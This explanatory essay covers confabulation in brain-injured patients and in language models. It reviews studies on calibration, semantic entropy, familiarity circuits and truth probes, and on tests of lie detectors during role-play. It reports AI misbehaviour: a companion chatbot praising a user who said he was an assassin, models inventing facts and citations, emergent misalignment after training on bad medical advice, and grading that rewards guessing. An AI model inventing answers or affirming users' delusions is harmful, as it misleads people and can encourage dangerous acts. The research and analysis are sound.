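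People do seem to get some internal warning when they confabulate, but it is weak and they easily override it. In the experiment with faces, people who had received the wrong photograph questioned their own motives more often than the others did, although only in 5% of their explanations. Dean also had some sense of his limits. When Baker asked whether Nixon had actually said that nobody in the White House had been indicted, Dean answered that he couldn't recall it. But under further pressure, he agreed that other words he had wrongly attributed to Nixon were close to the exact language.

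Feedback may explain much of this pattern. An insomniac who blames stress can nearly always find something stressful in his life, so his theory is never tested. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people give accurate reasons for a judgement when their culture has clear rules for making it and they get regular feedback on how well they follow those rules. Their examples include mechanics diagnosing a car. This supports the claim that outside correction matters, although Nisbett and Wilson think such people are accurate because they have learned the rules well, not because they have become better at observing their own minds.

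### What it takes to be corrected

Even a visit from C's supposedly emigrated brother, who was both a witness and the best possible evidence, did not correct C. An outside check works only if the person can notice the conflict, remember it and change what he says next. The volunteers who learned about the card trick could do this. Many were astonished, but they accepted what had happened. Johansson and colleagues also found that people who caught one switch became suspicious and watched more closely, so the researchers excluded later trials when estimating how often an unsuspecting person would notice. In healthy people, then, an outside surprise seems to activate internal monitoring. Similarly, a search result or a failed program test can correct a language model only if it changes the model's answer.

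The check also has to be independent of the claim. Baker questioned Dean sharply, but he had only Dean's account. Neisser thinks the questioning exposed less than one might have hoped and may even have made Dean more credible. The tapes exposed the errors because Dean had no influence over what was on them.

Another person who was present may remember too little to confirm what was said. Vanderbilt University's *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (2023) reports that a week after a conversation, both partners accurately recalled only 4.7% of the ideas in it, so each could confirm about nine out of 200 ideas for the other. Written notes last longer than memory, and the university recommends making them right after a meeting. But the note-taker can mishear or misunderstand, and the study found that notes improved the amount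 people recalled more than the accuracy of their recall.

A simple calculation shows how much independence matters. Suppose a woman is trying to remember whether a meeting was on Tuesday or Wednesday, and her memory for such things is right 80% of the time. She says Tuesday. A colleague whose memory is equally good, and who hasn't heard her answer, also says Tuesday. The chance that both are right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Given that they agree, the probability that it was Tuesday is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. If the colleague instead agrees with whatever she says, his agreement adds no evidence and the probability stays at 80%, though she may well feel just as reassured.

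Conversation can also make a person's memory less accurate. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing, the policy of transporting pupils between districts to racially integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in small groups with another student, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued persistently against the group's view. Many changed their minds. Goethals and Reckman then asked them to recall their original opinions and warned them that the answers would be checked. The students who had supported busing recalled, on average, having opposed it, and none of them said that the discussion had changed their position. Only the written record showed that it had changed their memories as well as their opinions.

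The philosopher Lucy Osler thinks chatbots make this danger worse. In "Hallucinating with AI" (2026), she argues that a model's false statements are only part of the problem. People increasingly use chatbots to think, remember and make sense of their lives, so a false belief can grow within the exchange, whether the model introduces the error or the user brings it and the model accepts and builds on it. On her account, a chatbot works both as a tool, like a notebook, and as something like a companion. It can store a delusion as a notebook does, but it can also agree with it, and that agreement can feel like confirmation from another person.

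One of Osler's examples is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion chatbot called Sarai. When he told it that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. A friend would probably have been alarmed, and might have called someone. We can't tell from this case whether Chail would have stayed at home without the chatbot, and Osler's argument is about how such beliefs can develop, not how often they do. People also encourage each other's delusions, sometimes in large groups, but a friend usually has her own view of what is going on and some information from outside the conversation. Chail's chatbot had no information about his life except what he told it, so its agreement gave him no independent evidence that his beliefs were true.

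## What people lose when body signals or memory fail

Healthy people have a body, a lasting memory, some means of judging where their thoughts come from, and other people to correct them, so it is hard to tell which of these keep them close to the truth. Injury or illness sometimes takes away one and spares most of the others, which gives a rough test of the four views.

If people rely on signals from the body, someone who loses those signals should start mistaking inventions for facts. If they rely on continuous memory, the people with the worst amnesia should confabulate most. On the monitoring view, people with a working monitor should say "I don't know" when they have little evidence, while a faulty monitor should lead to confabulation even when the evidence is good. And if people mainly rely on each other, hospital patients should be fairly good at telling fact from invention, because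 nurses and relatives contradict them every day.

Hospital cases don't support the social prediction. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who walked into another patient's room and called it her living room. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her little boy. Her children were all adults, and she got upset whenever anyone told her so. After four months she was no better. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes how such patients feel strongly that they are right and resist anyone who confronts them with the truth.

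### Amnesia without confabulation

Many people with severe amnesia don't confabulate, which is also evidence against the memory view. Asked what they had for dinner last night, they say they don't know. After a motorcycle accident, K.C., a Canadian man, couldn't recall a single event from his own life. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* quotes the philosopher Carl Craver and his colleagues, who say K.C. still understood that he had a past and a future and that nobody can undo what has happened. He could therefore know that he must have eaten dinner, even though he couldn't recall anything about it.

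People with developmental amnesia have had poor memory for events since childhood. Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and her colleagues described three of them in "Differential Effects of Early Hippocampal Pathology on Episodic and Semantic Memory" (1997). One had hippocampal damage from birth, one from age four and one from age nine. None could reliably recount what had happened that day, but all three went to ordinary schools, and their speech, reading and knowledge of facts were average or a little below. The condition is known for causing people to forget events rather than make them up.

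A supporter of the memory view can point out that none of these people had lost all their memory. Someone who says "I don't remember" still has to realise that there is something to remember, and K.C. could draw on a lifetime of general knowledge to do that. The hippocampal damage in developmental amnesia is also usually incomplete. These cases show that people can lose most of their memory for events without making things up to fill the gaps.

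Confabulation doesn't require an inability to take in new information either. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod studied 16 patients who could recall very little of a word list after a delay. Six had acted on their confabulations. Some of the patients were normal at recognising pictures and made-up words they had already seen, and those who did badly were no more likely to confabulate. Something besides forgetting must explain why some amnesic patients act on confabulations and others don't.

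### Schnider's reality filter

Armin Schnider, a neurologist in Geneva, thinks patients who act on their confabulations can't sense whether a memory relates to the present. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions really had spent years seeing patients. She remembered that work but thought she was supposed to be doing it that afternoon.

He and his colleagues test for this with two series of pictures.

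1. A patient watches a long series of pictures, some of which come up more than once, and says for each whether it has already appeared. When a kettle comes up for the first time, the right answer is no, and when it returns, the right answer is yes. She can go by familiarity, because only pictures that have already appeared will look familiar.
2. After a break, she watches a second series made from the same pictures. She must now count only repetitions within this series. The kettle looks familiar the first time it comes up, but the right answer is no, because she saw it in the earlier series. If she says yes, she has treated a memory of the first series as part of the second.

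Healthy people answer about as fast in the second series as in the first and seldom make mistakes. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate also do about as well as in the first series. Patients who act on their confabulations falsely claim far more often to have seen a picture already, even though they get a break of 30 to 60 minutes and healthy people get only one minute. Schnider reports that patients who made more of these errors were also more confused about the date, the place and their situation. As individual patients stopped making the errors, they also stopped confabulating and acting on false beliefs.

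One patient at first avoided the usual errors because he was so wary of the second series that he said no to everything. He began to make them when the researchers told him they would also count the repetitions he spotted.

In 14 patients who had confused reality for weeks or months, the damage overlapped most in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, towards the back of the part of the brain's underside that lies above the eyes. Healthy people use the same region when they repeat the picture task. Scalp recordings show an unusual electrical response 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture first appears in the second series, which is where the patients go wrong. Signals that reflect recognition and learning come later, at about 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider concludes that the brain sorts out memories that don't belong to the present before the person has fully recognised them, a process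 he calls reality filtering.

He thinks the filter evolved from a much older ability. Animals that have learned to expect food after a signal can also learn that the food has stopped coming, which psychologists call extinction. Monkeys with damage to this part of the orbitofrontal cortex have trouble learning this, and some cells there fire when an expected reward doesn't arrive. The psychiatrist never found her patients waiting, but she went on expecting them. In another experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned which face had the target as well as the others did, but they were slower to switch after it moved to the other face.

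This is probably the best clinical support for the idea that acting tests beliefs. The psychiatrist had a body, walked about and failed several times a day, but she didn't learn from it because her brain apparently made little use of the fact that nothing had happened. The failure doesn't have to hurt, since the region is also active when healthy people track neutral events with no reward at stake.

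The filter separates memories that matter now from memories that don't. It doesn't separate truth from invention in general, and even a perfectly accurate memory of 1985 should fail the test. Schnider thinks the brain stores thoughts again once it has sorted them, so that people know tomorrow whether they did something today or only thought about it. That would connect the filter with reality monitoring, but he offers less evidence for this second storage than for the picture results.

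Damage to this brain region is also a poor guide to who will confabulate. Only a minority of people with damage there confuse reality for long, and nearly all of them recover, sometimes after many months. Two of the 16 patients in the 1996 study had orbitofrontal damage and never acted on a confabulation. Schnider accepts that the picture task may predict little when researchers choose patients by disease rather than by how bad their memory is, and that it gives no information about many other confabulations.

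### Rival explanations

Doctors use the word "confabulation" for disorders that may have little in common, so an explanation of one may not apply to another. The woman with the suitcase added no false words when she recalled a word list. Another patient, a 42-year-old woman who had been hit by a car, added 37, while healthy people add about one. Yet she knew where she was, managed her own day and never confabulated in conversation.

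The oldest explanation for confabulation is that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory and avoid embarrassment. Schnider and colleagues tested this by asking about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a water-cove?" Nobody can remember the answers, so a patient who fills gaps should invent them. The confabulating patients answered no more of these questions than the others did. In *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues repeated the test with 29 amnesic patients. Scores are available for seven of the ten who acted on their confabulations. Four of those seven invented no answers, and none invented more than four out of 15.

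Many confabulating patients also say "I don't know" to questions about their own lives, such as what they did on 13 March 1985, just as healthy people do. But C was more willing than healthy people to answer such questions about himself, and Dalla Barba and Decaix (2009) described a patient who answered them so regularly that they called his condition "confabulatory hypermnesia". Nahum and colleagues also found that patients who gave more confabulated answers in an interview were somewhat more inclined to explain things that don't exist. So gap filling may account for some of what patients say when questioned, but it doesn't explain why a few of them act on their confabulations, for example by heading for the airport.

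Another suggested cause of confabulation is the wish for a better life. Many confabulations are cheerful, and a wish may well decide what a patient invents. But it is hard to see what wish could explain the belief of one patient in the 2012 study that he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who were both alive and visited him regularly.

Many neurologists have blamed confabulation on a failure of executive function, the ability to plan, switch between tasks and hold back a first response. The two problems often occur together and may improve together. But among patients with equally bad amnesia, those who act on confabulations do no worse on executive tests than those who don't. The 1996 study includes a man with severe impairment on all three of its executive tests who never acted on a confabulation, and a woman with at most mild impairment who did. Similarly, in a comparison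 by Marcia Johnson and two colleagues, a confabulating patient judged the sources of memories about as badly as patients with frontal damage who didn't confabulate. Because the comparison had only one confabulating patient, it shows only that poor source monitoring isn't enough to cause confabulation.

Gianfranco Dalla Barba, a neurologist, rejects the idea of a monitor. He separates temporal consciousness, the experience of remembering one's past, being in one's present and expecting one's future, from knowledge about the world. On his account, confabulating patients still have temporal consciousness, but it uses the wrong information. A patient who has forgotten yesterday but remembers his habits says he went to work, because that is what he usually did. La Corte, George and colleagues (2011), in *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation*, describe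 TA, a patient who confabulated about her own past, present and future but not about facts unrelated to her.

An experiment supports the point about habits. Patients studied some items once and others four times, then had to tell which were which. Confabulating patients mistook the repeated items for ones they had seen once, while other amnesic patients didn't. Clinical evidence also fits. In one of Dalla Barba's studies, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre, and most were so ordinary that a stranger couldn't have spotted them. One patient, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to hospital with a friend who needed treatment. The radiologist believed him, although the friend didn't exist and MG was there for his own brain scan.

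Dalla Barba and Valentina La Corte object that a brain region could compare a memory with reality only if it already knew what was real, so a theory with a monitor assumes a little person in the brain who does the remembering. They also doubt that anyone could check a memory of last night's dinner in 300 milliseconds. The first objection goes too far. A monitor can compare a signal with a threshold without knowing the truth, though it will sometimes be wrong, as people are. The second is more convincing, because a difference in brain activity at 300 milliseconds doesn't prove that the brain has decided by then. But Schnider's filter would only have to detect that a memory isn't current, which might take much less time than checking its content.

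Dalla Barba and La Corte hold that the hippocampus creates temporal consciousness, so a person who has completely lost the hippocampus on both sides should be amnesic and unable to confabulate. Schnider disagrees and cites patients who confabulated despite severe hippocampal damage. One was a young lawyer with inflammation of the brain who searched for her files because she thought she was due in court. Dalla Barba and La Corte reply that the inflammation on her right side was only mild. If they are correct, people need some part of their memory system to still work in order to confabulate, which is nearly the opposite of what the memory view would suggest.

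Brain maps haven't settled the argument. *Network Localization of Spontaneous Confabulation* used scans of 1,000 people to find which regions are normally connected to the damaged spots in 25 published cases of spontaneous confabulation. These spots were more strongly connected to the orbitofrontal cortex than spots where damage causes amnesia, which would favour Schnider. But according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*, researchers later argued that this method produces nearly the same map whatever data goes into it.

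### Losing touch or movement

No illness removes all the body's signals and leaves a person able to talk about it. The conditions relevant to the bodily view remove different signals.

| Condition | What the person loses | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Waterman's nerve damage | Touch and position sense below the neck | Movement, sight, balance, pain, temperature |
| Locked-in syndrome | Speech and nearly all movement | Sight, hearing, some eye movement, and usually much feeling in the body |
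| Denial of paralysis | Movement on one side, and often feeling there | Movement and feeling on the other side, sight, pain, hunger |
| Dreaming | Most outside input and nearly all movement | Eye movements, breathing, some signals from inside the body |

Ian Waterman was a 19-year-old butcher on Jersey in 1971 when a viral illness set off a reaction that destroyed the nerve fibres for touch and position sense below his neck. His muscles still worked, but he couldn't feel where his limbs were. He taught himself to sit, stand and eventually walk by watching his body and thinking about each movement. If the lights went out, he fell over. The neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole told his story in *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991).

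When Waterman taps his palm, his brain can still send the command and predict the touch, but it receives no touch signal to compare with the prediction. If people needed that comparison to tell fact from invention, he should have had serious difficulty doing so, but nothing in Cole's account suggests that he confabulated. Researchers have mostly studied his movements, so they might have missed a small loss in reality monitoring. He also substituted sight for touch to learn what his hand had done.

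People with locked-in syndrome have the opposite problem. Damage to the pons, part of the brainstem, cuts off commands to nearly all their muscles while they remain awake and aware. The main route from the cortex to the cerebellum also passes through the pons, so the damage probably disrupts some copies of motor commands. Jean-Dominique Bauby, a French magazine editor, dictated *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* (1997) by blinking his left eye as someone read out the alphabet. He describes cooking and eating elaborate meals in his imagination, though he knew that a tube was feeding him.

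One memoir can't represent everyone with locked-in syndrome. In "Cognitive Function in the Locked-In Syndrome" (2008), Caroline Schnakers and her colleagues adapted standard tests for ten patients and found that those with damage only to the brainstem performed about as well as healthy people. The tests covered memory and attention, not confabulation. Still, doctors don't regard confabulation as a usual feature of the syndrome, as they would if people had to keep moving to avoid confabulating.

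Neither condition removes interoception. Pure autonomic failure comes closest. In this disease, the nerves that adjust heart rate and blood pressure stop working properly, so people lack many of the bodily changes that normally accompany stress or effort. Some studies have found that their emotions are slightly duller, but they aren't known for confabulating. They can still feel hunger and pain, so this doesn't rule out that interoception helps people tell truth from confabulation, and nobody can easily test a person who feels nothing from inside the body.

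### Denying a paralysis

The bodily view is better supported by a condition that sometimes follows a stroke, usually in the right half of the brain. The patient's left arm is paralysed, but she insists that it works. Asked to clap, she may raise her right hand, move it through the air and say that she is clapping. Other patients with the same paralysis, and often the same loss of feeling, know they can't move, so the missing signals alone can't explain her denial.

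In "The Role of Motor Intention in Motor Awareness" (2008), Aikaterini Fotopoulou and her colleagues compared four patients who denied their paralysis with four who admitted it. They put a lifelike rubber hand where each patient's left hand would be. Sometimes patients tried to raise the hand themselves, and sometimes they expected the experimenter to raise it. When the hand stayed still, patients who denied their paralysis were more likely to say it had moved if they had tried to raise it than if they had expected the experimenter to. They seem to have mistaken their intention, or the prediction that came with it, for movement.

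In the earlier arithmetic, these patients have a prediction of 8 and a signal of 0, and they report 8. So failing to compare bodily signals with predictions can produce a confabulation. The experiment had only eight patients, but it fits what Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017) report in *Monitoring what is real*. Patients who deny their paralysis are also worse than other paralysed patients at remembering whether they performed an action or only imagined it.

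The denial can stop briefly. In the 1980s, Italian neurologists found that cold water in the left ear, which stimulates the organ of balance, made some patients acknowledge their paralysis. V. S. Ramachandran later tried this with an elderly woman who had been saying for days that both her arms were fine. After the cold water, she said that her left arm was paralysed and had been for days. Some hours later she again said that the arm was fine, and denied having told the doctors otherwise.

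She must have been taking in evidence of the paralysis all along, since she could say how long it had lasted. Cold water in the ear contains no information about an arm, so it probably helped her use evidence she already had, either by making the damaged half of her brain more active for a while or by shifting her attention to the left. Researchers don't know which, and cold water can also briefly improve feeling on the affected side. The condition mostly affects what patients believe about their own bodies, and many who deny a paralysis can still say correctly which hospital they are in.

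### Heard or only imagined

Researchers can study people with schizophrenia to test the theory that people hear voices when the brain fails to tag inner speech as its own. Fivel, Lavandier and colleagues (2026), in *Is it inside my head?*, asked 23 patients and 24 healthy people to listen to some words through headphones and imagine hearing others. Participants later had to say which words they had heard, which they had imagined and which were new. The patients did worse than the healthy people only on the words they had imagined.

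That partly fits the tagging theory. But the theory also predicts that patients will mostly err by claiming to have heard words they imagined, and the study found no clear difference between the groups in the direction of their errors. In a second task, people judged whether a sound came from inside or outside their heads. Sounds processed to resemble those in a large lecture theatre seemed to come from outside about 92% of the time for healthy people and 71% for patients. For unprocessed sounds, the figures were 14% and 22%. Patients therefore made both kinds of error more often, and those who made more of these errors weren't reliably worse at the word task.

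Perret, Lavallé and colleagues (2021), in *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations*, give some reason to look at the front of the brain instead. They studied 35 patients who heard voices every day despite treatment, and measured the paracingulate sulcus, a fold near the midline whose length varies widely between people. Patients with a shorter fold in the right hemisphere were less accurate about the source of words, and when they misjudged imagined words, they more often claimed to have heard them. They were no worse at recognising which words had come up. The study had no healthy comparison group, and fold length was unrelated to the overall severity of symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations.

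The tagging theory also assumes that producing a thought has the same physical effects as producing a movement, which critics have questioned, as Garrison and colleagues note. Their own experiment suggests a smaller role for the body. They gave 45 healthy people word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy", sometimes leaving out the second word for people to supply. People then said the whole pair, either aloud or silently. They later remembered whether they had supplied the second word better when they had spoken aloud. They had also spoken complete pairs aloud, so remembering that they had said a word couldn't have been enough to identify where it came from. Speaking seems to leave extra evidence that a monitor can use. Even these healthy people mistook imagined words for real ones more often than the reverse, so this error doesn't require an illness.

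### Dreaming

Every night, most people lose the ability to tell real events from invented ones while they dream. A dreamer can meet a dead uncle at a railway station and find nothing odd about it, then know as soon as she wakes that it didn't happen. The meeting is just as implausible during the dream as after it, so something about her must have changed.

Nearly everything that might help people tell what is real changes when they dream. In REM sleep, when the most vivid dreams usually occur, little from the outside world gets through, and the brainstem blocks commands to most muscles. Parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people plan and check their thinking are less active than when they are awake. Dreamers also lose track of recent events, including having gone to bed, and they have nobody to ask. Dreaming is poor evidence for any of the four views because supporters of each can cite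 it.

In two unusual kinds of dreaming, only some of these changes occur. In REM sleep behaviour disorder, the muscle block fails and people punch or kick as they act out their dreams. They can move, but they still believe the dream until something wakes them. Lucid dreamers realise that they are dreaming while their bodies remain paralysed. In "Real-Time Dialogue Between Experimenters and Dreamers During REM Sleep" (2021), Karen Konkoly and her colleagues asked sleepers simple sums such as eight minus six, and some answered correctly by moving their eyes. Some small studies have found more activity at the front of the brain during lucid dreams. This evidence favours the monitoring view, though lucid dreamers often train to have such dreams, and those in the experiment could evidently hear some of what went on in the room.

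### Adults who had already learned

In adults, these cases are strong evidence against the idea that people need constant touch, movement or new memories of events to keep from confabulating. Waterman and Bauby lost much of their bodily sensation or movement, and K.C. lost his memory of the events of his life. The patients who confabulated often had more sensation, movement or memory left. They seem to have lost the ability to judge whether a memory applied now, or whether something they intended had happened. The monitoring view explains this best, provided that "monitor" can mean several processes that fail separately. The woman who denies her paralysis and the psychiatrist looking for her patients probably don't have the same fault.

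But Waterman had been moving and touching things for 19 years before he fell ill, and Bauby for more than 40. An adult might keep an ability that he could never have acquired without a body, just as a man who goes deaf at 40 can still talk even though a child born deaf wouldn't learn to speak in the ordinary way. These cases therefore aren't evidence against the weaker claim that people learn to tell fact from invention by acting, sensing and remembering.

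To test that claim, researchers would have to study people who lacked the signals from the start. The child in Vargha-Khadem's study whose hippocampus was damaged at birth is close to such a case for memory, and she learned a great deal about the world. But she kept some memory for events, had a working body and grew up among people who corrected her. Cole and his colleagues have worked with a woman known as KS, who has lacked touch and position sense since birth. Their experiments examine how she moves and perceives the size and shape of her body, not whether she can tell a memory from something she imagined.

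Some of the brain structure involved may form before this learning starts. The paracingulate sulcus, a fold in the cortex, appears around the 36th week of pregnancy. That doesn't make the ability inborn, because having the fold doesn't mean having the ability, and by then the fetus has been kicking for months and may have learned from its own movements.

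## Whether models without a body or lasting memory can tell knowledge from invention

Unlike Waterman, Bauby and K.C., who had years of ordinary life before their illness or injury, a language model has never had a body or, by default, a memory that lasts between conversations. If a model can tell what it knows from what it is making up, even some of the time, the strongest versions of the bodily and memory views are wrong. Researchers have looked for this ability in models' confidence in their answers, their internal activity, and their responses to words that someone else has inserted into their replies.

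### How sure a model is

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic gave language models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model assigned to each option. For large models given the options in a suitable format, those probabilities roughly matched how often the options were right. The researchers also trained models to estimate whether they could answer a question. The models did this well on the kinds of question they had trained on, but their estimates were less well calibrated on new kinds.

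A model can be well calibrated without being able to pick out its own mistakes. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and gives every answer a confidence of 60%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. So researchers also measure how often a method gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

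A model's probabilities can also show how likely an answer is to be right when its text does not. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on exam questions after its initial training but clearly less so after the further training that made it a helpful assistant.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the 2024 paper that reserves "confabulation" for arbitrary errors, uses their arbitrariness to find them. In the method's simplest form, software asks the same question ten times and a second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If *p* is the share of answers in a group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups. For the question about the target of sotorasib:

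- All ten answers name KRAS G12C, and the entropy is 0.
- Seven name G12C and three name G12D, and the entropy is −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.61.
- The ten answers name ten different targets, and the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, this method scored 0.79 on the pairs measure, compared with 0.69 for a version that compared only wording. But the software, not the model, compares the answers, and the model may state the wrong target as smoothly as the right one. If the model makes the same mistake all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the method misses the mistake.

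Later methods use the model's internal activity instead. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, the classifiers scored 0.90, while semantic entropy scored 0.71. So a model's activity often differs when it is writing an invented name rather than a real one.

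### Familiar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found activity inside language models that partly distinguishes names the model can recall facts about from names it can't. They split the models' activity into features, which are patterns that each tend to respond to one kind of thing. Some features were active when the text named a basketball player, film, city or song the model could recall facts about, and others were active when it could recall nothing. When the researchers artificially strengthened the "known" features, a model invented facts about people it had no information on. Strengthening the "unknown" features made it decline questions about people it did know. These features therefore help to determine whether the model answers or declines.

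Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model declines by default. A question activates features that lead to a reply such as "I don't have enough information", and the model answers only if features for familiar names suppress those features. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the familiar name suppressed the refusal and the model said basketball. The model declined to answer about Michael Batkin, an invented person, but said that he played chess when the researchers switched on the familiarity features.

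The circuit also explains an error that researchers didn't induce. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall the titles of his papers. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that the mechanism for recognising a name seems to work separately from the one that retrieves facts about it. Schnider's patients make a comparable mistake when they say they have already seen a kettle in the current series because it looks familiar. In both cases the familiarity is real, but it doesn't establish that the model can recall the person's papers or that the kettle appeared earlier in the series.

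These findings are a problem for Park's argument that models can't tell what they know because they have no record of where they learned it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has no such record, yet it treats Jordan and Batkin differently. Familiarity is some guide to what a model knows, though a cruder one than a record of sources would be.

### What a probe can and cannot show

Other researchers have looked for a signal of truth itself with a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one, they run the model on statements they have labelled true or false and record its activations at the end of each. They then find weights that make a weighted sum of the activations high for true statements and low for false ones, and test the probe on new statements.

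A real model has thousands of activations at each step, but this example uses two. Suppose the probe's weights are 0.9 and 0.4, with a constant of −0.4. A statement that produces activations of 2 and −1 gets a sum of 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.0. The formula 1/(1 + *e*^−sum) converts this to a probability of 0.73 that the statement is true. A statement with activations of −1 and 1 gets a sum of −0.9 and a probability of 0.29.

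A successful probe shows that the information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, though the child doesn't use her bones to tell someone her age. To show that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2023 and made models' answers more truthful, so the information probably has some influence on what models say.

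The probe may also have learned something that correlates with truth in its training statements, such as how plausible a sentence sounds or how often people write similar ones. Training it requires labels from people who already know many of the answers, so its success doesn't mean that the model could sort the same statements unaided.

### Models playing a part

Role-play is a good test of these signals because it separates what a model says from what it has learned. Asked to be Charles Darwin in 1882, a model will say that light travels through an invisible ether. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether the model also represents such claims as true internally in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. For each of 15 characters, ten of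 them historical figures, they compared false claims the character would have believed with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

They also tested how firmly a model held to a false claim. They wrote the claim into the model's turn as if the model had said it, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of extra training. The last is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

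| Extra training | False claims tested | Rise in probe score | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | Beliefs of the character's time | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer course of character training | Beliefs of the character's time | 0.12 | 62% |
| Bad medical advice | Denials and endorsements of atrocities (for the score), 13 mixed topics (for defending) | 0.28 | 56% |

After the light training, the model almost always spoke as the character, but its probe scores for the character's false beliefs barely moved, and it usually retracted those claims when challenged. When a claim was true and the character would also have believed it, the model defended it 65% of the time. It often retracted a false claim while still speaking as Darwin or another character, so it hadn't just dropped the role. Telling the model to play the character, without training it, also left its internal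 signal largely unchanged. Sturgeon and colleagues call this kind of role-play shallow because the model can state a falsehood while its internal signal still marks the statement as false.

That doesn't quite show that the model can tell the character's beliefs are false. Those beliefs scored 0.43 on the probe's scale after the light training, which implies about 0.38 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. Statements about the ether sound more plausible than statements that Paris is in Peru, so the probe may be responding partly to plausibility, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Probe scores are also only loosely linked to the model's behaviour. The model defended about 7% of claims with a fairly low score and 27% of those with a fairly high one.

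*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, deception and lying on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many failed to pick out the falsehoods, and they did especially badly when the conversation already included replies in character. The paper presents a new probe that does separate true from false during role-play, so the models still seem to contain that information even where the older probes miss it. But anyone who relies on a probe has to check that it works in the situation where they use it.

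### Why training encourages guessing

If models carry signals like these, they often fail to use them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and colleagues attribute this to how models learn and how people grade them. They asked one leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some facts follow a pattern, but others, such as birthdays, are arbitrary. Nothing else about a person reveals their birthday, so a model that hasn't seen it can only guess. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this will happen with an idea that goes back to Alan Turing, that the number of things seen only once indicates how many haven't been seen at all. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings and 20 are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species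 is about 20%.

The same reasoning applies to training text. If *s* is the share of arbitrary facts in the text that appear exactly once, the model's error rate after its initial training satisfies

error rate ≥ *s* − *ε*,

where *ε* is small if the training set is large, there are many possible wrong answers and the model is well calibrated. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove a more general result, which is that a model can't produce valid statements reliably unless it could also be used to classify statements as valid or invalid. Errors in the classification reappear, roughly doubled, in what it writes.

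The birthday result applies to a model that imitates text after its initial training, and it assumes that questions resemble the training text. Such a model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know" more often than the text does, though this would make it less well calibrated. So the theory doesn't make confabulation inevitable. Kalai and colleagues think it persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that says "I don't know" has no chance. Developers who choose the model with the highest score therefore favor models that guess.

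Their remedy is to tell the model a threshold *t* and take away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

The expected score from answering is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right, *p*, is above the threshold, *t*. At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. If the model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If the chance is 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should respond "I don't know".

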